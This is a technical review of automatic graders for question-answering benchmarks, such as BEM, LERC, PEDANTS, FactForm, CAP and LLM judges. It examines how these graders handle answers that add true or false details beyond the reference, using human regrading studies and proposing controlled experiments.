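BEM starts from BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters. The researchers trained it in a single pass over the 9,090 pairs and did not search for better settings. Training took less than five minutes on one of Google's AI processors. They made three versions, each given different parts of what the raters had seen, and tested them on the 2,448 pairs with XLNet's answers.

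| What the model reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Candidate and reference | 89.27% |
| Candidate, reference and question | 90.70% |
| Candidate, reference, question and passage | 89.53% |

The question helps because it can supply a word missing from an answer. "Secondary school" can stand in for "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which types of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks about schools.

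Adding the passage made the model slightly worse, by 1.17 percentage points, or about 29 of the 2,448 pairs. Bulian and colleagues suggest three reasons: too few training pairs depended on the passage, those pairs were harder and perhaps less consistently labelled, and most of a passage is irrelevant to the comparison. When they inspected 100 random pairs, only 2 or 3 required a close look at the passage. In one such pair, the reference is "women" and the candidate is "Queen Bees", for a question about who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world. The two match only because the passage uses queen bees as a metaphor.

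They therefore chose the version that reads the question but not the passage. This lets BEM grade answers that have no accompanying passage. It also means that BEM imitates the verdicts of people who could check the passage, without having access to it.

### Results on extracted answers

BEM does much better than token F1 on pairs like those it was trained on. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the raters on the 5,831 test pairs. A tuned grader uses the cut-off that worked best on the training pairs.

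| Grader | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.69% |
| Token F1 | 75.95% |
| Token F1, tuned | 82.93% |
| BEM | 89.66% |
| BEM, tuned | 89.84% |

The researchers had removed identical answers, so exact match rejects every pair, and its 54.69% accuracy is the share of pairs that raters also rejected. BEM beats token F1 by 13.7 points, or by 6.9 when both are tuned. The lead held for all three answering systems, none of which was used to produce BEM's training pairs.

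BEM also came closer than token F1 to human ratings of whole systems. Human raters judged 96.76% of Luke's answers to *SQuAD*'s development questions correct. Luke's score was 97.03% with BEM and 94.99% with token F1. BEM slightly overrated BiDAF, at 84.60% against the raters' 83.25%. It also depended less on having several reference answers for each question. With only one, BEM scores fell by about 4 points, while token F1 scores fell by about 7.5.

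Bulian and colleagues then tested BEM on a harder dataset, NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions in which the system has to find its own passage. They sampled 300 answers that did not exactly match a reference, and their own manual judgments agreed with BEM on 87% of them. This shows that BEM works beyond SQuAD, but the answers again came from an extractive system, in which a keyword search found the text and a BERT model copied a span from it. They don't report whether BEM was mostly too lenient or too strict on the other 13%, about 39 answers.

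### The small experiment on generated answers

The paper's only evidence on generated answers is "a small experiment" mentioned in its limitations section, beside the warning about added middle names and more precise dates. Bulian and colleagues saw that BEM "will generally accept these more specific answers as equivalent answers", which they attribute to having trained the model only on extracted answers.

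The paper gives no figures from the experiment, so we don't know how many answers were tested, how many BEM accepted or how many of the added details were false. It also doesn't name the model that wrote the answers. The number of false details matters most, because accepting every added detail does little harm if nearly all of them are true. The remark is good evidence that BEM tends to accept answers, but we can't calculate an error rate from it.

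### What BEM can see in one pair

Suppose a benchmark asks "When was Mark Bils born?" and stores "1958" as the reference answer. One model correctly answers "1 December 1958", and another answers "22 March 1958", one of several wrong birthdays ChatGPT gave for him. The reference gives BEM only the year, which is the same in both answers.

BEM takes each case as a single line of text. The line begins with a start marker, followed by the candidate, the reference and the question, with a separator after each. For the second model, the line contains "22 March 1958", then "1958", then "When was Mark Bils born?". The first model's line differs only in the day and month.

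BEM can detect from this that the question asks for a time, that the candidate contains the reference, and that the extra words form a possible date. It has no access to a biography of Bils. Only what BERT retained from its earlier training could help it distinguish the two dates, and a model of that size is unlikely to have learned this professor's birthday.

Hugging Face's *answer equivalence bem*, a public reproduction of the model, includes an example of what BEM does well. The question asks what the weather is like in California, and the candidate "rain" scores near 0 against the reference "infrequent rain". The model can detect the omission because the missing word is in the reference. If the two answers are swapped, "infrequent" becomes an added detail, and nothing in the input shows whether it is true.

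When a classifier's input doesn't show whether a candidate is correct, its decision depends on its training. Suppose raters accepted a share s of the training pairs in which the reference is a bare year and the candidate is a full date in that year. If nothing in the input separates the correct dates from the incorrect ones, the best score the model can give each such pair is s. With a cut-off of 0.5, it will accept all of them if s is above one half and none if s is below it. For extracted dates, s was probably close to 1.

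### Three explanations

Bulian and colleagues blame the training data, but the missing passage and the definition could each contribute to the same behaviour.

#### Training pairs without invented details

An extractive system can copy the wrong day, such as the date of a different event from the same year, but it can't make one up. Raters who saw a year expanded into a full date would nearly always have found that the passage supported it, and BEM learned from their verdicts. The high share of acceptable pairs in the training set, 69.9%, would also push BEM toward accepting added details.

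Part of this could be checked without training a model. The ratings are public, and each records the rater's answers to the four questions. TensorFlow, which distributes a copy, describes an equivalent answer as one that has at least the same information as the reference and adds nothing superfluous. Counting the "yes" answers to the fourth question would show how many examples of bad additions BEM had to learn from. Most of these would presumably be padding or text copied from the wrong place, since the systems could not invent details.

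Some evidence suggests that such data do not always produce a lenient model. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) trained their own BERT on the same 9,090 pairs and report that it often rejected answers that added correct detail, such as "Bergen county, New Jersey" where the reference was "Bergen". However, they trained their model for seven passes instead of one, and they found these examples among cases where it disagreed with human annotators. The examples show that a model trained on these pairs can be too strict about added detail, but not how often this happens.

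#### No passage in the input

BEM's input doesn't include the passage, so the model can't distinguish a supported detail from an unsupported one unless its weights happen to encode the fact. This is true whatever data it was trained on.

Adding the passage may not have been enough. Bulian and colleagues trained a version that took the passage as input, but they don't report testing it on generated answers. Its training was also unlikely to teach it to check details. Every word of every candidate answer in the training pairs appeared somewhere in the passage, so checking whether the words were there would never have identified a bad answer. A model trained this way might accept 22 March even when given a biography that says 1 December.

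#### A definition that credits additions

Under the definition, a grader should accept a true full date in place of a bare year, so some of the acceptances in the small experiment may have been correct.

BEM seems to have learned that the order of the two answers matters. A symmetrized version, which treats the candidate and the reference alike, agreed with raters on 84.56% of the test pairs, compared with 89.66% for BEM. This suggests that BEM grades added information differently from omitted information, as the definition requires.

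But the definition's second condition rules out misleading details, so a grader following it need not accept false ones. If the definition gave no credit for added details, a model like BEM would reject added dates whether they were true or false.

The definition makes true additions acceptable, and BEM learned from its training pairs that additions usually are. BEM isn't given the passage, so it can't identify the exceptions.

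#### Leniency towards unfamiliar answers in general

A fourth possibility is that BEM is lenient about much more than added details when the answers differ from those it was trained on. Li and colleagues ran it on answers by FLAN-T5, a generative model, to questions that require reasoning about a described situation. BEM disagreed with human judgment on 702 of 1,688 answers, and its errors included accepting "Wednesday" for "Thursday" and "more" for "less". In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) report similar confusions, such as "apple" for "pear", in another matching model fine-tuned for the task. BEM's acceptance of an added day may therefore partly reflect a general weakness with short answers that look alike.

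By contrast, *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a benchmark of detailed questions about what an image shows, found that BEM's verdicts matched human ones in 96% of cases. BEM was stricter than the human in 3% of cases and more lenient in 1%. BEM's leniency therefore seems to depend heavily on the questions and answers it grades. Neither study looked at added details separately.

### An experiment that could separate them

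A search for later tests of BEM on added details alone found none. The closest is a benchmark by Yotkova and colleagues, which has separate classes for answers with valid additions and answers with invalid ones. They compared their own metric, CAP, with BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BERTScore and COMET, but not with BEM.

A simple, direct test would be to have the public reproduction of BEM grade pairs of candidates that differ only in an added detail, which the passage supports in one and contradicts in the other. For dates, the contradicted version could be made by replacing the true day with a random one, and middle names could be treated the same way. If BEM gives both candidates in a pair about the same score, it isn't checking the detail. Some candidates should also contradict the reference itself, for example with a wrong year. If BEM accepts many of those too, its problem is broader than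 added details.

Finding the cause would require retraining the model, which takes five minutes a run. The runs would need to vary independently in whether the training pairs include invented details, labelled as wrong, and in whether the model reads the passage. The table lists the expected result for each combination.

| Training pairs | Reads the passage | Details the passage supports | Details the passage contradicts |
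|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted only | no | accepts | accepts |
| Extracted only | yes | accepts | rejects only if the missing passage was the whole problem |
| Extracted and invented | no | same rate as for contradicted details | same rate as for supported details |
| Extracted and invented | yes | accepts | rejects |

The second row is the most informative. If a model trained only on extracted answers still accepts contradicted details when it has the passage, the training pairs are part of the cause. The invented examples in the third row might make the model stricter, but it would be stricter about true details too, because it still couldn't distinguish them from invented ones.

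The researchers could test the definition with another run that keeps the extracted pairs and the original input, but relabels a candidate as not equivalent whenever it contains the reference plus something more. A large fall in BEM's acceptance of both kinds of detail would show how much of its leniency comes from labels that gave credit for additions.

Even the version in the last row could only learn whether the passage supports a detail, not whether an unsupported one is false.

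A benchmark's makers could measure BEM's leniency on a sample of generated answers and correct for it without retraining the model. Bulian and colleagues did something similar in a different application, using BEM to help choose a short list of answers that should include a correct one. They used a tenth of their calibration data to estimate how often BEM wrongly accepted the system's top answer, then adjusted the results accordingly. This kind of correction can fix an average score, but it doesn't show which answers contain the false details.

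### A metric trained on generated answers

Two years before BEM, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020), in *MOCHA*, trained a metric called LERC mostly on generated answers. They collected human scores, from 1 to 5, for about 40,000 candidate answers to questions about a passage. Many of the candidates came from GPT-2, an early generative model, or from back-translation, which paraphrases a reference by translating it into another language and back. Like BEM, LERC is built on BERT and reads the question, the reference and the candidate. Unlike BEM, it was trained on generated answers and also reads the passage.

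In the paper's opening example, a story describes two heavily soundproofed doors, and the question is what feature the doors have. The reference answer is "soundproofed". The candidate answer adds that the soundproofing is heavy and is meant to stop the accused from hearing what is behind each door. Human raters gave it 5 and LERC gave it 4.98. Chen and colleagues say a grader needs the passage to score this answer properly, since the passage confirms the extra information almost word for word. They don't report how LERC would score an answer that invented a reason for the soundproofing.

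Other results in the paper suggest that it might not detect this. Before extra pre-training, a version given all the inputs had an average correlation of 0.726 with the human scores. Leaving out the passage gave 0.723, and leaving out the question as well gave 0.742. Chen and colleagues suspect that LERC may have learned to ignore the passage because few of the candidates required it. They attributed 9 of the final metric's 40 largest errors to a failure to use the passage.

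LERC also made at least one mistake of the kind that matters for dates. In one passage, a swordsman has a bounty on his head at 18 and leads a band of thieves at 19. A model was asked how old he was when the bounty was on his head, and it answered 19. The human score was 1, but LERC gave the answer a 5, even though both the reference and the passage contained the right age.

Generated answers don't necessarily contain many added details, either. In three of the four datasets for which Chen and colleagues used generative models, the average length of the candidates was within 0.2 words of that of the references. In the fourth, the candidates were 1.3 words longer on average. Thousands of such training answers can include few that go beyond the reference, so a training set for this purpose would have to include invented details deliberately.

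For a harder test, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of candidates in which one answer was better than the other, and LERC preferred the better one 80% of the time. The pairs cover problems such as negation, word sense and who did what to whom, but none of the listed categories compares a supported detail with an invented one. The instructions for their raters do include an example of an invented detail. The passage mentions "the company coffee machine", the reference is "With a coffee machine", and the candidate is "With a personal coffee machine". Raters had to score how closely the candidate captured the same information as the reference, which does not say whose machine it was.

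## Human regrading of model answers

The remark that BEM generally accepts more specific answers had no figures to support it. Several research groups have since had people grade models' answers by hand and compared automatic graders with their grades. The results depend partly on what the raters were judging. Some raters compared each answer with the reference, others looked up the facts, and several studies considered only the part of the answer that addressed the question.

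### InstructGPT's long answers

Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 models. Ten of the models searched for relevant passages before answering. The other two were zero-shot InstructGPT, which received only the question, and few-shot InstructGPT, which also received 64 sample questions with their answers. The researchers judged every answer themselves. They could use a search engine but did not see which answers were references.

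The table gives the percentage of answers that each grader accepted, for five of the 12 models.

| Answering model | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

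Averaged over the 12 models, BEM's scores were 7.6 points below the human scores, and the InstructGPT judge's were 2.9 below. The only model the judge scored higher than people did was zero-shot InstructGPT, which tended to write long statements with supplementary information.

People rejected 86 of the zero-shot answers. Kamalloo and colleagues found that 47 of these were "unattributable", meaning that no source supports their content. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4, used in the same way as InstructGPT, accepted 9.

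Total scores can hide these errors because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers partly cancel out. BEM accepted 191 zero-shot answers and people accepted 215, so the totals show only that BEM was stricter overall. At least 18 of the answers BEM accepted were wrong, so it also rejected at least 42 that people accepted.

The lenient errors may also have changed the ranking of the two InstructGPT versions. People scored the few-shot version 4.4 points higher, while the zero-shot version scored 4.0 points higher under BEM and 9.3 points higher under the InstructGPT judge. Without the unattributable answers, the zero-shot version's score would fall from 63.5% to 57.5% under BEM and from 77.1% to 67.1% under the judge, below the few-shot version's score in both cases. But this comparison is incomplete because the paper does not count the same errors for the few-shot version.

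These 47 long, unsupported answers are weak evidence about added details, because the paper does not report how many of them gave the right answer and then added something false. In its one printed example, InstructGPT is asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, and it names Jack Nicholson and elaborates. Nicholson won in 1976, so the name itself is wrong. According to a footnote to the paper's analysis of exact-match failures, the researchers annotated only the part of a long answer that gives the candidate answer. If they judged correctness the same way, they would have accepted a right answer with a false detail, and it would not be among the 86.

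In the same analysis, people accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. In 15.0% of these, or about 74, the answer and the reference differed in level of detail, such as "July 4, 1960" and "1960" for the date when the fiftieth star was added to the American flag. In another 9.3%, they used different forms of a name, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar". All three automatic graders accepted most of the answers that differed in level of detail. These results don't show how often a more specific answer is false, because the 493 include only answers that people accepted, and some of those were less specific than the reference.

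Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the comparison on CuratedTREC, an older set of 444 questions about news articles. BEM and the InstructGPT judge again scored the zero-shot version higher, but this time they did not overrate it. How much they overrate answers therefore seems to depend on the questions.

### EVOUNA and its instructions to raters

The human labels that Yao and Barbosa used to test their entailment grader come from EVOUNA, a much larger dataset by Wang and colleagues. In April 2023, Wang and colleagues put questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA to five systems: FiD (which reads retrieved passages), GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Chat. They removed questions whose answers change over time or whose references were badly malformed, which left 3,020 from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They then labelled the answers themselves.

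The raters judged whether each answer was correct "according to the question and golden answers". They did not have to look up the facts. Three of their guidelines concern extra information:

- If an answer gives a direct reply and then an explanation, the rater judges only the reply.
- If a question needs an exact date, the day, the month and the year must all be accurate.
- If a question needs a detailed location, each part of it must be accurate.

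The first rule makes false details in an explanation irrelevant to the label. "Einstein was born in 1879. His birthday was 10 March" would count as correct despite the wrong birthday. The date rule applies only when the question needs an exact date, and a reference of "1879" suggests that this one doesn't. If a rater applied the rule to "10 March 1879" anyway, the reference would have no day to check it against. A grader that accepts false details can therefore agree perfectly with EVOUNA's labels.

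The labels do show how automatic graders handle long answers in general. On Natural Questions, string matching accepted about 4% of the answers that people rejected, and rejected about 20% of those they accepted. For a GPT-3.5 judge, the figures were about 12% and 20%. For string matching, Wang and colleagues used exact match on FiD's answers and checked whether the other answers contained a reference answer.

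Extra text mostly made this judge too strict. Its accuracy was 90% on answers of up to 35 tokens (words or parts of words) but 40% on answers of more than 175. Bing Chat wrote the longest answers, and the judge rejected about 35% of its correct answers to Natural Questions. The judge ranked Bing Chat last of the five systems on that dataset, although people considered about 80% of its answers correct.

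When Wang and colleagues told the judge to ignore background information, its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions fell from 69.5% to 65.7%. Asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy to 80.4%. These figures show that long answers can confuse a judge, but they don't measure whether it notices a false detail, since the raters also had to ignore false details in explanations.

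### Judging support separately

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) collected separate human judgments of whether an answer was correct and whether its extra content was supported. It tested Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, each with passages to read.

Graduate students judged the correctness of 1,200 responses, considering only the part that answered the question, and accepted 961. A GPT-4 judge accepted 89% of these and 13% of the 239 that the students rejected. Of the responses the students accepted, 448 had a token F1 score of 0.3 or less, and 61% of these scored low mainly because they were more elaborate than the reference.

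In the paper's example of extra content, a model asked for the capital of Canada answers Ottawa and adds the city's population. The paper calls checking such additions "challenging without an oracle", meaning a source that has the correct answer, so it tests only whether the given passage supports them.

For this second test, the students judged other responses, which the models had written when given the correct passage. The passage fully supported 85.3% of the 544 responses, partly supported 9% and did not support 5.7%. In one partly supported response, GPT-3.5 gave a dragonfly's top speed as about 30 miles per hour and its cruising speed as 10 to 15. The passage gave a top speed of 22 to 34 and a cruising speed of 9.9.

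The partly supported responses are the closest match to correct answers with an unsupported detail, but their unsupported part may be the answer itself, as it is for the dragonfly. The students judged correctness and support on different sets of responses, so the data don't show how many correct answers contained unsupported details. Some of those details may also be true, such as GPT-3.5's mention of the Irish town of Mullingar when asked where the band One Direction is from.

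Automatic graders did worse on support than on correctness. For correctness, GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human judgments, compared with 0.54 for BEM. For support, GPT-4 was again the best grader, with a correlation of 0.55 when it compared the response with the passage.

### Labels based on facts

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) regraded 998 of EVOUNA's answers against the facts. They drew answers to different questions, in nearly equal numbers from each combination of benchmark, system and EVOUNA verdict. Nine graders scored all 998, including FactForm, which Feng and colleagues had built from an LLM judge and a search of Wikipedia.

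Human annotators then labelled 400 of the answers, including all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three other LLM judges. The remaining 233 were a random sample of the rest, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all 998. The annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves. They counted an answer as correct if it answered the question without "a material factual error". They judged 272 answers correct and 112 incorrect, and could not give either label to the other 16.

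Here, lenient error is the average score a grader gives to incorrect answers, and strict error is 1 minus its average score for correct answers. BEM gives scores between 0 and 1, so a lenient error of 0.395 doesn't mean it accepted 39.5% of the incorrect answers.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 |
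| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

BEM and PEDANTS were the only graders whose lenient error was larger than their strict error. PEDANTS is a small classifier that Li and colleagues trained on BEM's 9,090 pairs and on examples written by GPT-4. It follows rules adapted from quiz competitions. One rule accepts additional information that doesn't contradict the question or the reference, while another rejects irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions. A false day added to a correct year passes the first rule and fails the second, but PEDANTS can't apply the second because it has no evidence to check the day against.

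The training of BEM and PEDANTS may explain part of their leniency. But the wrong answers in this sample include wrong names, wrong years and replies to a different question. BEM is known to confuse answers such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday", which could account for much of its 0.395. That figure is an average over all wrong answers, so it is weak evidence of how BEM treats those with a correct core and a false detail.

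LLM judges tend to be stricter. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, had people regrade GPT-4o's answers using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The next table compares its LLM judge with three others, using rates calculated from each study's results.

| Study | Judge | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% |
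| *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* | GPT-4 | 13% | 11% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | LLM judge | 3% | 15% |
| Feng and colleagues, correct or incorrect | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 20% |

The studies used different questions and different definitions of a correct answer, so small differences between the rows mean little. The low lenient rates are also not evidence that judges catch false details. Under the rules of the first two studies, a right answer counts as correct even if its explanation contains a false detail, so a judge that accepts it makes no error.

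#### Why the direction of the errors matters

Feng and colleagues were interested in grading because developers use grades to choose how a model should state its confidence. Suppose two rules, a and b, assign probabilities p_a and p_b that an answer is correct. The Brier score of each rule is the average squared gap between its probability and the label, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, so a lower score is better. If a grader gives an answer the score s and the true label is Y, the grading error changes the difference between the rules' Brier scores (a minus b) by the average of

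−2(p_a − p_b)(s − Y)

In a pilot study, exact match marked 48 of 115 correct answers as wrong and accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, so all its errors favoured whichever rule was less confident. The chosen rules scored 0.239 better than the model's own stated confidence under exact match, but 0.103 worse under human labels.

Accepting a false detail has the opposite effect. Suppose "10 March 1879" should fail, but the grader accepts it. Rule a gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and rule b gives it 0.5. With the true label, their squared gaps are 0.81 and 0.25, so b does better on this answer. With the grader's label, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.25, so a does better. The difference between the squared gaps, a minus b, changes by −0.80, which matches the formula. A grader that accepts false details therefore favours the rule that is more confident in them.

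### How FactForm treats a more specific answer

FactForm was the most accurate grader overall in the main test. It works in three steps:

1. **Evidence.** A language model reads the question, writes up to three search queries and receives passages from Wikipedia. It then writes a short factual note, or reports that the passages don't settle the question. It never sees the candidate answer.
2. **Form.** An LLM judge reads the question, the references, the note and the candidate. It records whether the candidate commits to one answer and how that answer compares with the references. If the answer doesn't match a reference, the judge checks it against the note. If the answer differs from every reference and the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge uses its own knowledge. It also checks for a material error and estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.
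3. **Score.** A program converts the form into a number. A reference match gets 1. Without a match, an answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it, with fixed values in between for less certain cases. A material error multiplies this number by 0.25. The final score is 90% of the result plus 10% of the judge's probability.

The instructions count an answer as a reference match if it is "more specific" than a reference and consistent with it. Their example is a full date where the reference has only the year. If the reference for Mark Bils's birth is "1958", then "22 March 1958" is a match, and the judge skips the step that compares the answer with the note.

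Only the check for material errors can then lower the score by much. It covers errors in what the question asks for, such as the wrong year for an event. The judge must ignore errors in details that the question doesn't ask about. A wrong day in reply to "When was Mark Bils born?" could count as material, because the day is part of when he was born, but a wrong birthplace added to the same answer would not.

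Suppose the judge puts the probability that a fact-checker would accept "22 March 1958" at 0.8. If it finds no material error, the final score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. If it recognises the wrong day as a material error and lowers its probability to 0.1, the score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.235.

The judge needs the correct date to recognise the error. A note about a birth will often include the full date, because the model writing it must list every acceptable answer it finds. But the note may give only the year, and for 212 of the 998 questions the retrieved passages did not settle the question. In either case, the judge has to rely on memory. The note is also unlikely to cover details on other subjects, because FactForm searches only for what the question asks.

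Feng and colleagues kept the answer out of the search so that it could not influence the evidence. A false answer therefore cannot lead the search to pages that seem to confirm it, but FactForm also cannot look up details that the answer adds.

The material-error check made little difference to overall accuracy. FactForm's balanced error, the average of its lenient and strict errors, was 0.077 with the penalty for material errors and 0.083 when the researchers rescored the answers without it. Such errors may be rare in answers that match a reference, or the check may often miss them.

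FactForm's advantage came mostly from accepting correct answers that were not in the references. For example, one reference gives an outdated answer, Cleveland, for Ohio's largest city. FactForm accepted Columbus, which the note confirmed was correct. The advantage also depended on the model used as judge. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error on the answers that all four LLM-based graders scored was 0.071, higher than the other three graders' 0.050 to 0.051, though these differences could be due to chance.

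### How much the 4% figure shows

Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct are factually wrong. The answers that FactForm classed as reference matches include the more specific ones, and annotators judged 98% of these matches correct.

These figures suggest that answers consistent with the reference rarely contain a serious error. If that holds generally, accepting added details does little harm to a benchmark's average score, and outdated or incomplete references are a larger problem.

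But the 4% is a share of all the answers that EVOUNA accepts, including those that add nothing to the reference. If one accepted answer in ten adds a detail, up to 40% of those details could be false. If half of the answers add one, the limit is 8%. Feng and colleagues don't report how many do. FactForm's form records "equivalent" and "more specific" separately, but the paper combines them in its results.

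The labels also leave out errors that the annotators did not consider material. If only the year of birth seemed to matter, an annotator could accept an answer with the right year and a wrong middle name. Some of the 4% may also be wrong because they agree with an outdated reference, rather than because of added details.

The estimate is based on 187 labelled answers from systems that were current in 2023. About a fifth of the sample came from FiD, whose answers averaged fewer than five tokens and left little room for extra details. Current models contain more factual knowledge, which should reduce the share of false details, but they may also add more details to each answer. The figure could therefore be higher or lower today.

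The graders did worse on the answers that EVOUNA accepts than overall. On this group, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.244, and the judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" had one of 0.192. Graders seldom reject correct answers that match a reference, so most of this error probably comes from giving credit to wrong answers. If so, FactForm gave the wrong answers in this group nearly half credit on average.

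Feng and colleagues gave outside evidence, FactForm's notes, to the "correct or incorrect" judge, which is instructed to consider substantive extra details. The judge's balanced error on the same group fell from 0.192 to 0.092, lower than any other grader's. Its lenient error on all answers fell from 0.027 to about 0.006. The group contains few wrong answers, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

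### What regrading cannot isolate

These studies give each answer a single verdict on correctness. When a person rejects an answer that a grader accepts, the core answer may be wrong, a part may be missing, or an added detail may be false. Because the studies don't label added details separately, none of their lenient error rates measures how often a grader accepts false details.

Raters can agree with one another and still all miss the same error, such as a wrong day in a date. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), three people graded answers to 1,200 TriviaQA questions and agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. That figure doesn't show how many errors all three missed.

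Real answers also don't come in matched pairs that differ only in whether a detail is true. Models probably make more mistakes about obscure people, so answers with false details tend to be about different subjects than answers with true ones, and perhaps differ in length and wording. If a grader gives the false ones lower scores, those differences may be the reason rather than the error. Matched pairs, like those proposed for testing BEM, would rule this out.

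Collecting enough natural examples would also take a lot of labelling. Even if every error in the 4% were a false added detail, researchers would have to check about 2,300 accepted answers to find 100. They could start with EVOUNA, whose answers are public, select the answers that contain more than the reference, and label each added detail as true, false or impossible to settle. This would directly estimate t, the share of added details that are true, for the five systems.

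## Tests on constructed answers

Real answers rarely come in pairs that differ only in whether an added detail is true, so researchers have to write such pairs. For example, if the reference answer for Mark Bils's date of birth is "1958", they could write "1 December 1958", which is true, and "2 December 1958", which has the same length and format but is false.

Constructing answers also lets testers include as many false details as they need. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make, and a test built from them can't show how often a grader will encounter false details in practice.

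### Eight classes of answers

Yotkova and colleagues used this approach to build CAP-Correctness, a benchmark of 8,827 examples. They took questions and correct answers from three multiple-choice exam datasets (OpenBookQA, ARC and MMLU), ranging from primary school to undergraduate level. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote the candidate answers, given the question, the correct answer and one of eight classes of answer to write. The table lists the classes from best to worst, with the first three tied. The last column gives the average score, out of 100, on the researchers' own metric, CAP.

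| Class | What the model had to write | Average CAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The reference, word for word | 98.8 |
| Equivalent | The same meaning in other words | 84.6 |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also correct | 36.7 |
| Overinclusive-valid | The reference and one short piece of correct, relevant information | 50.1 |
| Partial | Only part of the reference | 83.6 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | The reference and one short piece of incorrect or unsupported information | 39.2 |
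| Invalid | A plausible wrong answer that does not directly contradict the reference | 13.0 |
| Contradictory | An answer that contradicts the reference or rejects the question's premise | 3.2 |

Only the two overinclusive classes are relevant to added details. The order of the classes is a design choice, and Yotkova and colleagues note that a different ranking of partial answers and valid additions may suit some applications.

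Each example's label is the class that the prompt asked for. To check the labels, two annotators split 1,638 of the examples between them and reclassified them. Their agreement with the original labels was 0.779 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because no example had two annotators, this doesn't show how often people would agree with each other.

The labels are less reliable as a record of which additions are false. The instruction for the overinclusive-invalid class allowed "unsupported" additions, and these could be true. Yotkova and colleagues describe the annotators' guidelines and practice examples, but they don't mention a step for looking up the added facts.

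### How CAP scores an addition

CAP first uses a small language model to turn the reference and the candidate into plain statements. It then scores entailment in both directions, with the weights already described:

D(x → y) = P(entailment) + 0.30 × P(neutral)

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → candidate) + 0.15 × D(candidate → reference)

Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the reference is "carbon dioxide". One candidate correctly adds that it makes up about 0.04% of the air, and another wrongly says 4%. The reference neither entails nor contradicts either figure, so a classifier that used only logic would give both candidates a score of 0.405.

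A classifier that has learned something about the atmosphere might give the candidate with the 4% figure a 0.6 probability of being neutral and 0.4 of contradicting the reference. D(reference → candidate) would then fall from 0.30 to 0.18. The score would be 0.85 × 0.18 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.303, and CAP would rank the true addition higher.

The next table shows how often each metric scored a valid addition above an invalid one. Random guessing would get 50%.

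| Metric | What it measures | Valid addition ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Overlap of words and phrases | 34.8% |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 27.7% |
| METEOR | Word overlap, allowing synonyms | 36.4% |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word representations from a language model | 30.9% |
| COMET | Quality score from a model trained to rate translations | 41.6% |
| CAP | Entailment in both directions | 69.5% |

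CAP was the only metric that did better than chance. The comparison did not include BEM or any LLM judge.

Although CAP favors true additions, it gave them an average score of only 50.1, compared with 83.6 for partial answers, which the benchmark ranks lower. It ranked a true addition above a partial answer only 16.3% of the time. A partial answer follows from the reference, so it scores well in the direction that has 85% of the weight.

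### Knowledge of the world or cues in the answers

The other metrics' poor results are a reason to be cautious about CAP's success. ROUGE-L only compares words, so it cannot detect whether an addition is true. If the valid and invalid additions had been otherwise alike, it should have scored close to 50%. It usually gave higher scores to the invalid ones, which suggests that they were shorter or closer in wording to their references. Ties count as failures and may explain part of the gap below 50%. If there were no ties, reversing ROUGE-L's rankings would have been right 72.3% of the time, slightly more often than CAP.

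This means that truth is not the only thing that varies in the benchmark, though it does not prove that CAP relied on length or wording. As defined, the ranking test can also compare a valid addition to one question with an invalid addition to another, so differences between questions may affect the result.

Yotkova and colleagues attribute CAP's success to the classifier detecting some contradiction between the reference and the false addition, for which CAP gives no credit. The average scores suggest that something else also contributes. Invalid additions scored only 1.3 points below the purely logical score of 40.5, while valid ones scored 9.6 points above it. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from valid additions that the classifier treated as following from the reference, although high and low scores may cancel out in these averages.

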